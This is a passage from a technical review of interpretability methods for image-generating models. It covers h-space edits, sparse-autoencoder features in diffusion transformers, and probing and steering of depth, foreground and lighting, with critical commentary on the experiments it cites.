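where d is the cosine distance between CLIP's vectors for the original and target descriptions. For "face" and "smiling face", d is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.30 and the edit stops at step 513. Turning a photograph into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait has d = 0.56 and a threshold of 0.15, and the edit runs until step 321. A Pixar face stops at 446, a happy dog at 430 and a factory in place of a church at 301.

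These step numbers come from the rule and do not measure when the model determines whether a face smiles. They are still informative, because Kwon and colleagues tried other stopping points and found that stopping much earlier left the smile incomplete and stopping much later degraded the image. They chose the rule's constant of 0.33 by trial and error, but it worked on all five of their datasets.

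Single-step edits show more clearly how timing affects the result. When Park and colleagues changed x_t only at step T, they got coarse changes, such as a different age or species. Changing it only at 0.6T gave finer ones, such as a new facial expression or nose colour. The spatial patterns of the directions also shifted from broad shapes to fine texture.

Park and colleagues infer that text prompts also have less influence on the later steps. They compared the sets of responsive directions that 50 captions produced in Stable Diffusion. The sets were far apart until about 0.7T and then moved closer together. However, they measured how the bottleneck responds to the noisy image, not the finished pictures.

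### Spillover and skip connections

The portrait swap by Haas and colleagues showed that skip connections carry the background past the bottleneck. The edits by Kwon and colleagues had the same limit and seldom changed the overall style or peripheral objects.

The skip connections also create a mismatch. In the step where the experimenter shifts h_t, the decoder receives bottleneck features for a smiling face together with skip features from a face that isn't smiling. At the next step the encoder reads the slightly altered image, so the skip features begin to reflect the edit. *Training-Free Content Injection Using h-space in Diffusion Models* (2024) addresses the mismatch by gradually blending one image's bottleneck features into another's and adjusting the skip connections to match.

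Directions that are meant to be local often change the rest of the face. Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*, start with a separate Jacobian for each region of the image, such as the eyes and the mouth. The leading singular vectors for the mouth region change the mouth strongly, but nothing stops them from changing the eyes as well. Kouzelis and colleagues therefore split each region's Jacobian into two parts:

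J^(i) ≈ C^(i) + A^(i)

The joint parts C^(i) of all regions share one set of directions in h-space, which produce global changes such as a different gender. Each individual part A^(i) uses only directions perpendicular to the shared ones. An algorithm alternates between fitting the joint and individual parts until they converge. It uses 30 joint and 5 individual directions.

The method was tested on 5,000 faces using the ratio of pixel change outside the target region to pixel change inside it. A lower ratio means a more local edit.

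| Method | Close eyes | Smile | Red lips | Gaze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asyrp, guided by CLIP | 3.95 | 4.32 | 3.75 | 6.04 |
| Haas and colleagues, whole-image Jacobian | 5.18 | 4.30 | 6.61 | 4.05 |
| Jacobian of the region | 3.66 | 3.62 | 4.32 | 3.53 |
| Individual part of the region's Jacobian | 2.87 | 2.73 | 3.26 | 3.07 |

Removing the joint part made every edit more local, but the change outside the region was still about three times the change inside, partly because the outside is a much larger area. Some spillover is expected because the method makes the individual directions for the eyes perpendicular to the shared directions, but not to the individual directions for the mouth.

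Kouzelis and colleagues applied all the methods at the same nominal strength, which doesn't guarantee equally large edits. For example, the whole-image direction did not fully close the eyes, and a small change inside the region raises the ratio. Fixing the amount of change in the target first, as Wu and colleagues did in StyleSpace, would have made the comparison fairer. The bottom two rows are the most comparable because they differ only in whether the joint part was removed.

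### Prompts and transformers

Most of this work used models that generate one kind of image without a prompt. In Stable Diffusion, some of Park and colleagues' directions caused abrupt changes, and edits at the first step were drastic and unpredictable except in landscapes without a main object. The leading directions also depended on the prompt, so a user can't expect one fixed set to work for every prompt. With the prompt "lion", for example, all of them added features of a lion.

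Transformer-based generators have no bottleneck to edit, which is a more basic problem. *Latent Space Editing in Transformer-Based Flow Matching* (2023) raised this doubt about U-ViT, an early diffusion transformer. Park and colleagues also left open whether a transformer's activations have the flat geometry that their method assumes.

*A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses "bottleneck" in a different sense. It studies the vector that specifies what a transformer should generate, such as an object class, and finds that the differences between classes are concentrated in a few dimensions with large values. Kwon and colleagues' bottleneck instead represents the half-finished picture, including things that no prompt mentions.

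### Repeated edits and stored factors

At each step, the U-Net computes the bottleneck activation h_t from the noisy image x_t, and only the next noisy image carries over to the following step. An edit that adds Δh at hundreds of successive steps therefore pushes the image in the same direction repeatedly, unlike a single change to a GAN's latent code. It could build up a smile gradually even if the model had no internal variable for smiling.

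An edit is weaker evidence about how the model works when the experimenter can choose the shift more freely. The network f_t has about half a million weights in its two main layers and can compute a different shift for every image and step. The model was trained on celebrity photographs and CLIP supplies the concept of a Neanderthal, so a successful Neanderthal edit mainly shows what the later layers can generate. The averaged smile shift is better evidence. It is a single vector that works for new faces at every step, which leaves little room for computing the smile outside the model, so the model must respond consistently to that direction.

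In the smile experiment, the smile remained even though the last 500 or so steps ran without any shift in h. But as Kwon and colleagues note, the predicted image at that point already has nearly all its visual attributes, so the remaining steps may only have sharpened an existing smile. A more demanding test would stop the shift much earlier and measure h at the next, unedited step. If h had moved toward the smile direction by itself, the model would be representing the change as a smile. If h had returned to its usual values for a neutral face, Δh would look more like a way to control the mouth's shape.

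Park and colleagues' edits avoid the repetition because they change x_t only once, and the model then denoises as usual. The edits do not show that the effect passes through the bottleneck, because x_t also feeds the skip connections. One could check by making the same edit while holding h at its original values for all the remaining steps. Any change that still appeared in the image would have bypassed the bottleneck.

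None of these edits tests whether the model uses the smile direction when it generates an ordinary smile. That would require the equivalent of ablation, removing the component of h_t along the direction at every step and counting how many generated faces still smile. The swap by Haas and colleagues comes closest, because it inserts activations that the model produced and changes the content of the picture. But it replaces all 32,768 values at every step, so it can't isolate the effect of the smile direction.

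## Sparse features and transformer-based diffusion models

Methods for h-space find at most a few hundred directions, and they need a bottleneck, which transformer-based generators lack. Since 2024, researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a dictionary of thousands of directions from the activations of any layer in a U-Net or transformer.

They also had doubts about single units. Tousi and colleagues had found many GAN units with no common theme among the images that activate them. This could happen when a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose a layer has only two units, and dogs, grass and sky correspond to the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit is positive for dogs and negative for both grass and sky, so it has no single meaning. But if each image position shows only one of the three, the two values together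 always identify it. A dictionary of three directions therefore describes this layer better than a list of its two units. Several of the models below have layers with 1,280 channels, but pictures contain far more than 1,280 kinds of thing.

### The autoencoder

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. For the activation vector h at one image position, an SAE computes a list of coefficients s and then rebuilds the vector from them:

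s = σ(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_act)

h′ = W_dec s + b_pre

Training learns the matrices W and the offsets b by minimising the reconstruction error ‖h − h′‖². The function σ keeps the list of coefficients sparse, for example by setting all but the k largest to zero. Other SAEs penalise the sum of the coefficients in the loss. Each column f_i of W_dec is one direction of the dictionary, usually called a feature, so h is approximately b_pre plus a sum of a few features, each multiplied by its coefficient s_i.

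To change a feature during generation, one adds a multiple of its direction at chosen positions:

h_new = h + A f_i

Setting A = −s_i removes the feature's contribution, much as ablation does for a unit, and setting A = s_i doubles it. Setting A to a positive value where s_i is zero inserts the feature. Because the edit starts from h rather than h′, whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place.

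Training does not label the features, so Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, automated the labeling with a vision-language model. The model receives the images that activate a feature most, with the active areas painted blue, and writes a description. It then classifies single images as fitting the description or not, and its accuracy is the label's score.

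Like the label of a GAN unit, such a label describes only what activates the feature, not what it does. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined language model features for which they had reliable interpretations of both what activates the feature and what it does. The two interpretations were not equivalent for 70.7% of these features.

### Giving a bunny the features of a pig

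Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on four of the 11 blocks through which the prompt enters SDXL Turbo's U-Net. For each block, they used the update it makes (its output minus its input) at 384 million image positions. Their best SAEs have 5,120 features, with 160 active at a time.

To test the features, they generated pairs of images from the same starting noise and nearly the same prompt, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". A segmentation model marked the animal in each image. Within each mask, they calculated each feature's share of the total coefficients, then ranked the features by how much this share differed between the two images. Finally, they generated the bunny again while subtracting features typical of the bunny and adding features typical of the pig. The resulting image has visual traits of both animals.

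They repeated this for 296 pairs in nine categories of edit, using CLIP to measure how well the new image matched the other prompt and LPIPS to measure how far it had moved from the original. One baseline transferred single neurons, chosen from the 51,200 in each block, in the same way. Another, activation steering, transferred the whole difference in activations. For a given LPIPS distance, SAE features gave the best match in every category except deleting an object, where the object often just moved to another part of the image.

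Steering was nonetheless highly effective, and the SAE's results approached those of steering as more features were transferred. This must happen because transferring all the features transfers the whole activation except for the reconstruction error. The SAE adds the ability to transfer only part of the difference.

Surkov and colleagues also counted how many of the selected features came from each block. One late block supplied most of the features for colour, material, background and style, and another block supplied most of those for objects, content and pose. The block at the bottleneck supplied few, and they conclude that it has little causal effect. But they selected features by how active they were, not by their effect on the image, so the count can't establish this. An earlier block also supplied few features, but editing it by hand had strong effects.

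The features carried over to SDXL Turbo's four-step process and to ordinary Stable Diffusion XL without retraining. In the ordinary model they needed one adjustment. At each step that model predicts the noise both with the prompt and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε_empty + w(ε_prompt − ε_empty)

If a feature shifts the predictions with and without the prompt by the same Δ, the guided prediction also shifts by only Δ. Surkov and colleagues therefore add the feature in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the run without it. If the two shifts are equal and opposite, the guided prediction moves by (2w − 1)Δ, where w is the guidance weight. For a typical weight of 7.5, this is 14Δ.

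### FLUX and other transformers

Shabalin and colleagues applied SAEs to FLUX.1, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. FLUX.1 begins with 19 "double" blocks, which process image and text tokens with separate weights. The researchers focused on the image tokens after one of the last double blocks. At first, more than 99% of the SAE features were dead, meaning they almost never activated. The SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance in FLUX.1's activations, because most of that variance lies along a few dozen directions. After the researchers rescaled the activations to have equal variance in every direction, fewer than 30% of the features were dead.

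Shabalin and colleagues then added single features to a rectangle of the image during the first five of seven steps. The image often changed to match the feature's label, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. For example, an anime feature affected "A cartoon" but not "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. They illustrate these effects with examples and don't score them against another editing method. The dependence on the prompt resembles the GAN result in which doors appeared on buildings but not in the sky.

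Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *D-Scope* for SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two transformers that generate an image in one step, and for the slower model that SANA-Sprint was derived from. They trained 150 SAEs and searched for features with text queries. For each feature, they took the 64 image patches on which it was most active, converted them to vectors with the image-text network SigLIP 2, and averaged the vectors. To make a dress red, they subtracted the text vector for "dress" from that for "red dress" and picked the feature whose average was most similar to the result. They then added the feature's direction inside a mask of the dress at every step.

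The baseline is a dense direction, the difference between the activations for the original prompt and for a prompt that describes the edited scene. An edit's gain is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the masked region and the query. Across 1,000 test cases, single features from the best dictionary achieved 86% of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint, 78% on Nitro and 86% on the slower SANA model. Outside the mask, the best SANA-Sprint features changed the picture slightly more than the dense direction did (an LPIPS of 0.166 against 0.147).

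A single direction from a dictionary trained without labels can therefore achieve much of the effect of a direction made for the task. The percentages are probably too high, though. SigLIP 2 both selected the features and graded the edits, so a feature whose edits score well on SigLIP 2 but look wrong to a person would still rank highly. Xu and colleagues also chose the best strength separately for each image, which raises the average even for a poor direction. The benchmark doesn't include a random direction, so it can't show how large this increase is.

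*DifFRACT* addresses the choice of features more directly. It uses transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) from its input. An MLP is the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately. The method replaces FLUX's MLPs with transcoders, holds the attention weights fixed, and builds a graph of how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one.

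When the prompt is "a white stop sign", FLUX often draws a red one. The graph for an image feature that is active on red areas explains this. Features of the words "stop sign" increase its activation, features of "white" decrease it, and the increase is often larger. *DifFRACT* tests this explanation by suppressing the red feature together with three others, chosen by different methods. An annotator judged 240 images per method, from eight prompts, without knowing which method had produced each image.

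| How the three other features were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| red feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
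| from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over co-activation in producing the right colour is not statistically significant, but the graph destroyed fewer objects. It still destroyed the strawberry every time for the prompt "a blue strawberry on a white plate".

"Suppressing" understates this intervention, which multiplies each coefficient by −80, whereas ablation would multiply it by zero. The layer receives eighty times the feature's usual contribution in the opposite direction, which almost certainly puts it in an off-distribution state. The experiment shows that these features can control the colour, but it is much weaker evidence that FLUX relies on them when it draws an ordinary red stop sign. Setting the coefficients to zero would be the natural test of that.

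### Features across denoising steps

An SAE trained on single steps doesn't show when a feature enters the picture, because most of what is active at one step was already active at the step before. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, remove the inherited part first. They record the activations a_0 to a_5 at six points of the denoising process, in a cross-attention layer at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each point after the first, they fit a linear prediction from the previous one and keep only the remainder:

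r_i = a_i − (W_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

The linear predictions alone explain 67% of the variance at the later points. Yeung and colleagues join a_0 and the five remainders into one vector and train a single SAE on it, so each feature describes a whole course of activity over time. Of this SAE's features, 64% have at least three fifths of their effect in one transition between points. When they trained the same SAE on the raw activations instead, only 4% of features did.

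To check the timing, they switched the prompt at one of four known points during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They then estimated the switch point from when the five features whose coefficients changed most act. This estimate was correct in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% for the SAE trained on raw activations, which is no better than guessing among the four points.

This test changes the prompt and measures the effect on the features. It shows that timing can be read from the dictionary, but Yeung and colleagues leave the features' causal role open. They also tried steering by adding the difference between the features of two images while keeping the LPIPS distance fixed at 0.25. Their SAE raised the CLIP score for the target prompt by 0.337, while transferring the average activation difference without a dictionary raised it by 0.319, and the uncertainty is far larger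 than the gap. So although the dictionary is clearly better for describing the process, it did not clearly improve control over it.

In DiT-XL/2, the transformer of Peebles and Xie, they switched the object class at one of three points during denoising. Five features from their SAE identified the point in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for an SAE that receives the step number. However, a classifier given only the total change in the coefficients was right about 85% of the time with the first SAE and 90% with the second, so most of the timing information here lies in the size of the change.

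In *DifFRACT*, suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two of FLUX's four steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them during the last two never did. This is consistent with the graphs, where text tokens account for 89.9% of the contributions to image features at the first step and 5.4% at the last.

### Changing the request

Some SAEs are trained on the text encoder, which runs before the denoiser. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained one on the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. To label each feature, they generated four images with and without it and had a multimodal model list the differences. Adding features labelled "elderly", "desert" and "blonde hair" to new prompts produced matching images.

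Since Stable Diffusion's denoiser can't alter the text vectors, this edit is similar to typing another word. It shows that the encoder has a direction for "elderly" and that the denoiser responds to it. Finding out how the denoiser turns that direction into wrinkles and grey hair requires intervening in the denoiser itself.

Olson and colleagues used CLIP to check 100 edits. The images' similarity to the original prompt fell from 0.264 before editing to 0.216 after. Adding the label to the prompt raised the edited images' score to only 0.228, a gain of 0.012 compared with the loss of 0.048. They don't report how similar the unedited images were to the longer prompt, so it is unclear whether adding the label would raise the score of any image. They also found Stable Diffusion 3.5 much harder to steer, which they attribute to its three separate text encoders.

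Models such as FLUX blur the distinction between the prompt and the denoising process, because their text tokens change inside the denoiser. The cat features in *DifFRACT* belong to text tokens, but switching them off is an intervention in the denoising process, because an experimenter can do so at the third step and leave them on at the first.

### Concepts that a model fails to draw

SAEs can also help find gaps in what a generator produces. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* could compare only the object classes its segmenter recognised. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced these fixed classes with 32,000 learned features. Their SAE works on the activations of DINOv2, a separate network for analysing images, rather than on those of a generator.

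They took 10,000 photographs with captions, generated an image from each caption, and compared the average activity of every feature k in the two sets:

δ(k) = sigmoid(mean in generated images − mean in real images)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and δ is 0.5 for a feature that is equally active in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if δ is above 0.9. A δ below 0.1 means that the concept's mean activity is at least 2.2 lower in the generated images.

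Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky suppressed concepts such as bird feeders, DVDs and the blank white areas of documents, and exaggerated wood texture, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 between their δ values, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. Concepts that are rare in photographs tended to have the largest gaps.

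The dictionary is outside the generator, so it can't be used to identify the cause of a gap. The caption may be too vague, as Bohacek and colleagues found in some cases, the text encoder may fail to represent the bird feeder, or the denoiser may be unable to draw one. Inserting a bird-feeder direction inside the denoiser could help distinguish the last two possibilities.

### Problems with learned dictionaries

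An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the missing part may matter. In *DifFRACT*'s graphs for image features, earlier features account for 46% of what drives the target, while errors account for 30%. Part of that 30% comes from cutting the search short, but an explanation that leaves out so much is incomplete. The problem is smaller for editing, because adding a direction to the original activation leaves the missing part unchanged.

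An SAE can have a low reconstruction error without learning a useful dictionary. One of Xu and colleagues' SAEs explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features. Subtracting an average activation before training increased the number of usable features by a factor of 1.8 to 4.4 in two of their three types of SAE, and improved the edits in 22 of 24 comparisons. The third type already had more than 12,000 usable features, and having more didn't reliably help.

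Two other problems, known mainly from language models, particularly affect ablation. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones, such as a feature for each breed of dog. In absorption, a general dog feature exists but stays inactive on poodles because a poodle feature activates instead. Either way, ablating one dog feature would leave some dogs in place, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that feature's direction.

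The usual precaution is to treat related features as a group, as *DifFRACT* does with up to six at a time. In its experiment on baseball bats, the result depended heavily on which group was suppressed. Suppressing features that are active on the words "baseball bat" replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images. Suppressing features for related words such as "batter" and "glove" did so in only 6.3%, but in 87.5% it left a bat-shaped object that was no longer recognisable as a bat. Suppressing both groups made the bat disappear almost every time, leaving a recognisable object in 2.1% of images.

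Dictionaries also differ between training runs, even on the same activations. Bohacek and colleagues describe ordinary SAEs as highly sensitive to the random seed. They use an archetypal SAE, in which every direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights. This keeps the directions close to states the network actually reaches and makes the results more stable. Dictionaries differ between methods too. Shabalin and colleagues built one directly from recorded activations, and its labels scored about as well as those of their SAE. But its features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's more often represented objects such as hats and faces. As with the latent directions that researchers found without labels, there may be many equally good ways to divide up the same space.

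El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, avoid the ambiguity by fixing the concepts in advance. They wrote 1,500 prompts from a list of attributes, such as blond hair, a boat or a coffee cup, and collected the text vectors that Stable Diffusion 3.5 receives for them. Each attribute has its own block of ten numbers, which is zero whenever the prompt lacks that attribute and otherwise has the same learned values in every prompt. Training fits these values and a decoder W to minimise

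‖X − Wσ(Y)‖

where X holds the text vectors and Y the blocks. To change brown hair to blond, one clears the first block, fills in the second and decodes. This worked in all of the more than 50 images that El Harzli and colleagues inspected, including combinations of attributes that were absent from the training prompts.

Supervision solves the naming problem, but it can't discover new concepts because the dictionary contains only those someone listed. The edits also sometimes changed other parts of the image, so a block with one name can still have several effects. The method has so far acted on text vectors, so a fair baseline would be changing "brown" to "blond" in the prompt. El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case.

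### Units or directions

Few researchers have applied unit dissection to diffusion models for its own sake. Single neurons appear mostly as a baseline for SAE features, and they do worse but still work to some extent. In the transfer experiments of Surkov and colleagues, neurons also moved images toward the other prompt, but with more unintended changes. In FLUX, Shabalin and colleagues found that MLP neurons were generally harder to describe than SAE features, but a few had exceptionally high scores. Those neurons were active on connected areas with a fixed meaning, like the object units of a GAN. Shabalin and colleagues think these neurons probably affect the image, but they did not report switching them off.

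There is even less evidence on single attention heads. Zarei and colleagues added up all the heads in a block, so their ranking of blocks can't show what any one head does. *DifFRACT* mentions methods that score individual components for a concept or edit the concept through directions in cross-attention. Its own graphs keep the attention weights fixed, so they show where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there.

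The comparisons so far may also underrate single neurons, because a neuron in SDXL Turbo could represent one thing when its value is positive and another when it is negative. Surkov and colleagues ranked neurons by the absolute difference in their values between two images, without separating the signs. A good first step would be to repeat their comparison with each neuron split into a positive and a negative unit.

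## Probing and changing depth and foreground in a diffusion model

Stable Diffusion draws rooms and streets with convincing depth, although it learned from flat images without depth labels and prompts hardly ever specify how far each part of a scene is from the viewer. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether the model computes the layout of a scene internally and uses it to draw. They trained probes to predict the layout from the model's activations, then altered the activations until the probes predicted a different layout, and checked whether the picture changed to match.

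### Reading the layout

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, each in 15 denoising steps. They discarded violent or sexual images, distorted ones, and ones without depth, such as comic art. This left 617 images, of which they used 246 to train the probes and 371 to test them. Generated scenes have no true depths, so they used two existing networks to label the images. TRACER marked the pixels of the main object, and MiDaS estimated the relative depth of every pixel.

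The probes read the output of a self-attention layer, which has between 320 and 1,280 numbers at each position. The depth probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. The foreground probe computes two such sums, one for the object and one for the background, and picks the larger. Chen and colleagues enlarged the resulting grid to the size of the image and trained separate probes for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps. They scored the foreground with the Dice coefficient:

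Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the predicted mask and B is TRACER's mask, so a perfect match scores 1. For depth, they used root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better.

| Network that the probe reads | Dice, step 5 | Dice, step 15 | Depth RMSE, step 5 | Depth RMSE, step 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained denoiser, average | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Image autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
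| Untrained denoiser, best result | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The untrained denoiser has the same architecture but random weights. Its poor scores show that a probe can't find the layout in just any large set of features. For the foreground, though, this baseline is easy to beat. Main objects tend to be near the middle of a picture, so a fixed blob in the centre might also score 0.30 or more.

Probe accuracy rose steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off. The probes outlined the main object by step 2 and the layout of a hotel room by step 5, when the decoded picture still looked like noise to a person. TRACER could not find the object in such pictures, and MiDaS failed on the room until step 11. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because each learned from activations at its own noise level, whereas TRACER and MiDaS were built for clean photographs. A probe trained directly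 on the noisy latent would show more clearly what the denoiser adds.

### Moving the object

To change the layout, Chen and colleagues took the mask of each test image and shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide. They then generated the image again from the same prompt and starting noise. At each chosen layer they paused the network and computed

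g = ∂L(probe(h), new mask) / ∂h

where h is the layer's activations and L is the loss the probe was trained on. The gradient g gives the change in h that most quickly brings the probe's answer closer to the new mask. They kept the probe's weights fixed, updated h repeatedly until the probe reported the shifted mask, put the new h back, and let the network continue.

They did this in the self-attention layers of the decoder during the first five steps. Late interventions could not move the object, which fits the early rise in probe accuracy. For depth, they shifted the whole depth map in the same way and edited all 16 layers during the first three steps.

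With five random shifts for each of the 371 test images, there were 1,855 interventions of each kind. TRACER and MiDaS then analysed the new pictures. The median Dice between the requested mask and the object's actual position was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures without intervention. For depth, the median RMSE fell from 1.02 without intervention to 0.63. The depth probes themselves had an error of 0.53 at step 5, so much closer control through them was unlikely.

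In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues copied an object's depth values to another place in the depth map, and a second object appeared there in the image. When they made the copy more distant, the new object moved back, sometimes with added blur. They also shrank the distant copy in the map to respect perspective, so their edit specified the new object's smaller size. They edited the maps by hand and report only examples.

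### What a sceptic can still say

The probes alone could not rule out that the layout signal is readable but unused, like unit b in the toy generator. The intervention makes this unlikely, because changing an unused signal would have left the object where it was. General damage to the activations is also a poor explanation, because the object tended to move towards a place the experimenters had chosen at random.

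It is less clear that the probed direction is responsible. Chen and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately. With ordinary gradient descent, the change at every position would be a multiple of one direction, the difference between the probe's weights for object and background. If the gradient for two channels is (3, 0.1), gradient descent changes the first channel 30 times as much as the second, while Adam's first step changes both equally. The edit can therefore move channels that the probe barely uses, and one of those might shift the object. Repeating the experiment with changes confined to the probe's direction would settle whether that direction is responsible.

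The depth result is also ambiguous, because shifting a whole depth map shifts the outlines of the objects in it. The edit may therefore work by moving objects rather than by changing a variable for distance. Placing a second object at different depths gives better evidence of a distance variable, but there are only a few examples. The same two models, TRACER and MiDaS, labeled the training images and graded the results, but this matters less here than it did for age or lipstick, since anyone can see whether an object has moved 100 pixels.

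### Extracting depth, orientation and lighting

Several later studies read more properties of the scene without changing them. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used real photographs with human or measured annotations, so they didn't have to rely on another network's labels. They added noise to each photograph, ran Stable Diffusion on it, and averaged the features over marked regions. A linear classifier then used these averages to predict how pairs of regions were related. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 50 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect classifier.

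| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is one farther away? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| Is one the other's shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 |
| Does one support the other? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 |
| Are they parts of one partly hidden object? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
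| Are they the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 |

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP, cannot generate images, yet they do about as well as Stable Diffusion on most questions. Stable Diffusion's high scores therefore do not show that it uses depth or shadows when it generates an image.

StyleGAN can output a depth map itself. In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023) looked for a fixed offset d such that, whenever G(w) is a bedroom, G(w + d) is the depth map of that bedroom. They fitted d to the output of a depth-estimation network on about 2,000 generated scenes, without changing StyleGAN's weights. Other offsets gave surface normals (the direction each surface faces), albedo (the surface's colour without the effects of lighting) and shading.

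StyleGAN's average depth error was 0.102, compared with 0.124 to 0.139 for four specialised predictors. This comparison is biased towards StyleGAN, because the network used as the reference also supplied the targets for fitting StyleGAN's offset. StyleGAN did worse than the specialised predictors on surface normals.

As a control, Bhattad and colleagues searched for an offset that swaps the left and right halves of the picture and found none, so this method can't make StyleGAN perform every image transformation. But swapping halves requires moving the picture's contents, which producing a depth map does not, so the failure may reflect only the difficulty of moving things. A better control would be a map that keeps everything in place but has no physical meaning. Although the method intervenes on the latent code, it replaces the photograph with a map and doesn't change the scene's depth, so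 it belongs with the studies that only read a factor.

Du, Kolkin and colleagues extended the approach to several kinds of generator in *Generative Models* (2023). They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. At rank 8, the product is a sum of eight rank-one updates. The adapted network outputs normals, depth, albedo or shading through its usual image decoder.

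In Stable Diffusion, rank-2 LoRA adapters added only 0.04% to the number of weights and still gave good normals, and 250 labelled images were enough for credible results. The same training failed on a U-Net with random weights, so the added weights rely on what the model had already learned. But 0.04% is about 400,000 weights, far more than in a linear probe, and they change the computation in many layers. With 4,000 examples, the average error of the normals was 20.3° for LoRA and 28.5° for a linear probe. Du and colleagues suggest that some of this gap may come from the adapters combining information across layers. Some may also come from new computation that the original model never performs. Du and colleagues say it is unclear how the models use this information when they generate images.

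*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) trains shallow networks on the frozen features of video generators to recover 3D points, depth and camera position, again without intervening on them.

### Changing the light

Lighting is convenient to intervene on because it can change while every object stays in place. In *StyLitGAN*, Bhattad and Forsyth (2022) searched StyleGAN's latent space for directions that change an image's shading but keep its albedo. These directions add or move shadows, glossy highlights and light reflected between surfaces, with consistent effects across scenes. Bhattad and colleagues later combined them with their latent offsets for extracting scene properties. When they changed the lighting, the extracted normals varied less than those from specialised predictors. This is a useful check on entanglement because it measures whether changing the lighting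 also changes the normals.

For diffusion models, researchers have mostly used trained predictors to guide sampling. *Readout Guidance* (2023) attaches small networks to the frozen features of a U-Net to predict properties such as depth and pose, then uses their predictions to steer generation. *PractiLight* (Erel, Dabral and colleagues, 2025) does the same for lighting in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

For 100 pairs of images showing the same scene under different lighting, they first copied the activations of one type of layer from one image's denoising run into the other's. Copying self-attention activations brought the result closest to the image that supplied them. Because the copied activations came from the model itself and the two images differed only in lighting, this is fairly direct evidence that these layers carry lighting information that affects the picture.

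Erel and colleagues then trained a LoRA of about 790,000 weights on 4,000 simple synthetic scenes to predict a map Î of the light that reaches each surface directly. To relight an image, they compare Î with a desired map I at each step and add a correction to the predicted noise:

correction = γ · ∇L / ‖∇L‖², where L = ‖Î − I‖²

The gradient is taken with respect to the noisy image, and γ sets the strength. People preferred the relighting to IC-Light's in 67.0% of comparisons. IC-Light was trained on about 10 million images.

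This correction gives weaker evidence about the model's internals than the edits of Chen and colleagues, because it can change anything in the noisy image that improves the reader's prediction. Without safeguards, the scenes lost much of their structure and style. Erel and colleagues therefore copied attention queries from the original run and added a second network that preserves edges. Without the copied queries, the LPIPS distance from the original image rose from 0.30 to 0.46, although the lighting matched the request slightly better.

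### Motion and physics in video models

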